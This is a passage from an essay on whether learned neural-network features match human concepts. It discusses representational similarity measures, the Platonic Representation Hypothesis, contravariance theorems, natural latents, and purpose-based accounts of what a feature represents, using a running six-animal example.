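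Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between distributions, which gives more weight to differences between unlikely outputs. If two models are within ε of each other by this measure, their representations differ by at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions and a value of 1 is a large difference. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, this bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.0001. Even the two-dimensional image classifiers were too far apart for the bound to apply.

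Identifiability narrows the choice of measure but doesn't determine how to weight the features. Tripling the feather coordinate doesn't change the output if the output vectors' feather coordinates are divided by three, so we can't tell from the output whether the robin is closer to the penguin than to the bat. Someone who cares about those distances needs another reason for choosing the weights, such as the argument by Kornblith and colleagues that scale affects how a network learns. Nielsen and colleagues don't claim to have found the one right measure, and their results cover only the final activations and output vectors. Comparable results for earlier layers remain an open problem.

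### Whether models converge

If independently trained models consistently learned the same features, those features would not depend on a random seed or on one researcher's choices. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that models' representations are converging in this way. As networks grow and learn more tasks, they propose, the representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from pictures and others from text.

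They give three reasons to expect this: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. Under certain conditions, the inner product of their representations becomes:

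f(a)ᵀf(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

P(a, b) is the probability of observing both close together. If robins and eagles appear together four times as often as expected by chance, the logarithm is log 4, or about 1.4. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either, the frequencies are the same for pictures and sentences, so both networks learn the same similarities.

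Real pictures and sentences correspond only partly. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", but they found that the representations of vision and language models matched better when captions were more detailed.

Their main evidence comes from nearest neighbours. For each captioned picture, they found the items closest to it in a vision model and the items closest to its caption in a language model, then calculated the share that appeared in both lists. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, which means fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. This is far from complete agreement, though well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance with the roughly one thousand items in this kind of test.

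Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, checked whether the growth in agreement came from the measures. Larger models have more dimensions and more layers from which to pick the best score, and we have already seen that both can inflate the results. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions and recalculated the best score each time. They then rescaled the real score s using the level τ that shuffled data exceeded only about 5% of the time:

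calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

For example, if τ is 0.40, a CKA of 0.50 becomes 0.17.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for nearest-neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, the paired models agreed more on which items were neighbours, but there was little evidence that they agreed on the distances.

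Gröger and colleagues present this as a refinement of the original hypothesis. For our question the refinement is substantial, because agreement about a few neighbours leaves most of the geometry undetermined. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are supposed to converge to. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis as convergence "up to some transform", which again requires a choice of invariance.

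### Hard tasks and contravariance

Yamins and Nayebi make a stronger claim about networks that solve the same task. They build on contravariance, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them should be more alike.

Their first theorem assumes that the inputs to the ReLU step in two networks match up to a linear transformation and a shift, both at one layer and at the next. It shows that individual units at the earlier layer must then match too, apart from their scale, because each ReLU unit bends the function the network computes at the point where the unit switches on. A linear transformation can't remove these bends, so they have to line up in the two networks.

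The argument covers only units that the task uses, meaning units that switch on for some inputs but not others and affect the next layer. If every solution to the task needs at least 300 such units in a layer of 512, then at least 300 of the 512 units, or about 59%, must match.

A second theorem shows that if two networks match at a late layer and have no redundant units, their earlier layers almost always match too. Exceptions have zero probability when the weights are chosen at random.

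Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the search for the right metric to compare models with brains is "a bit moot", because on hard tasks even loose agreement guarantees strict agreement. This would be a strong answer to the objection that the choice is arbitrary, but it rests on assumptions that nobody has established for real networks or brains. Real networks and brains may have redundant units, and training doesn't choose weights at random, so it could favour the exceptional cases where the guarantee fails.

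The theory also doesn't determine how much weight each feature should get. Yamins and Nayebi note that networks with the same features can have different numbers of copies of each, which changes their RSA and CKA scores. In our example, nine copies of the feather unit would change the distances between animals exactly as tripling the feather coordinate does. They propose removing such redundancy before comparing distances. That is reasonable if the copies make no difference to the task, but it again makes the task the standard for which differences matter.

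### Natural latents

A different approach starts from the world that models learn about. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that another has the information needed to reconstruct the first agent's concepts. A latent here is a hidden variable that explains observations, not a sparse autoencoder feature.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observations, X₁ and X₂. The theorem assumes:

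- **Agreement on observables:** both models give the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation:** in each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the value of the hidden variable.

Alice's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if hers also satisfies:

- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines the variable, and so does X₂ alone.

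A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated regions of a container. We can estimate it from either region, and once we know it, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region gives almost no further information about the other.

The proof is short. X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Bob's variable, so it must contain all the information they share. Redundancy means that Alice's variable consists entirely of such information, so Bob's variable determines hers. In the other direction, Bob could use X₁ as his variable, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know X₁. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂.

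Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, which matters because exact natural latents are rare. Some sets of observations don't have even an approximate natural latent.

Suppose Alice and Bob observe the head and tail of one of our six animals. Species is a natural latent here because either part reveals it and, if we ignore differences such as age, knowing it makes the details of the head and tail independent. But BIRD isn't one, because an eagle's head makes an eagle's tail more likely even when we already know that the animal is a bird.

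Bob's variable determines BIRD because it determines the species. But the species also determines each of the other 63 sets of animals, including the set of robin, whale and trout. The theorem gives Alice and Bob a reason to distinguish the six species, but not to prefer one grouping over another.

BIRD could qualify if the observations were different. Suppose each enclosure in a zoo holds either birds or fish, with each animal's species chosen at random within that type, and X₁ and X₂ are two animals from the same enclosure. Either animal reveals the type of enclosure, and knowing the type makes the two animals' species independent. The natural latent is then the variable with values BIRD and FISH. The concept that satisfies the theorem's conditions therefore depends on how Alice and Bob divide the world into observations, which the theorem assumes is already settled.

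Convergence is also limited as a justification because models can converge on something other than the intended concept. If a hundred networks learn from photographs in which every wolf stands on snow, they may all learn to detect snow. Their agreement would show that the feature isn't an accident of one training run, but not that it matches WOLF. Huh and colleagues also point out that researchers often design models to imitate people, so agreement between models and people may partly reflect that aim.

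### Purpose

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that agreement between models can't by itself show what the models represent. They use Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state usually occurs when a dog is present but sometimes occurs when a horse is present in poor light. The state might represent dogs and be wrong about the horse, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and be right every time. We can't tell which from correlations, and finding the same state in a second model wouldn't help.

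Feature F raises the same problem. Its activity on the bat could be a mistake about birds or a correct response to flight. Landau and Keren favour an influential answer, which is that a state's content depends on its function. On this view, F's activity on the bat is an error if training preserved F because it helped the model answer questions about feathers, but correct if F was preserved because it helped with questions about flight. Some versions of this view require an evolutionary history, but Landau and Keren follow Shea in allowing functions to come from learning and design as well.

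This kind of function belongs to the model, but the person comparing F with a concept also has a purpose, which can determine which respects matter for the comparison. Suppose the operator of a wind farm wants to stop the turbines when animals might fly into the blades. Among our six animals, the robin, the eagle and the bat are at risk, so F makes no errors. For someone counting birds in a nature reserve, the intended concept is different, and F makes two errors on the same six animals.

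We can also use a purpose to decide cases that a list of labelled examples doesn't cover. A hotel protecting guests with feather allergies can ignore a plucked chicken because it has no feathers, but a food inspector checking poultry can't.

But a purpose may not settle every case. Someone counting birds may never have considered whether to include a chick that is halfway out of its egg. They can make a rule, but that makes the concept more precise rather than revealing what it always covered. If they make the rule after seeing the feature's score, they can also choose whichever rule raises that score.

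It may also be unclear whose purpose or judgement counts. Most people would defer to a zoologist about BIRD, but the speaker, the listener and a bystander may disagree about RUDENESS, and none of them is obviously the expert. Taking the majority view is a common solution. However, individuals often disagree with the majority, as they did in the odd-one-out task, so even a feature that matched the majority perfectly would often differ from any one person's judgement.

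A more basic worry is that a researcher can choose the purpose after seeing the results. A researcher who hoped F meant "bird" could see the result for the bat, claim that the purpose had always been to detect flying animals, and report a perfect match. The remedy is to state the purpose, and how to decide doubtful cases, before testing the feature. Ideally, someone else would choose the test cases. The researcher could still rename F after the test, but the new name would be a new hypothesis that needs its own test.

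A purpose that everyone accepts gives a standard that is partly objective and partly only shared. Agreement doesn't make the purpose right. The whole staff of a wind farm could agree to protect birds and ignore bats, and someone who cares about bats could reasonably object. But once the staff have settled on protecting birds, it is a fact that F would stop the turbines for bats unnecessarily, whether or not they agree that it would.

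People chose the length of a metre and could have chosen another, but their choice didn't determine how many metres tall a door is. Similarly, a comparison between a feature and a concept can have a right answer even though people had to choose what to compare.
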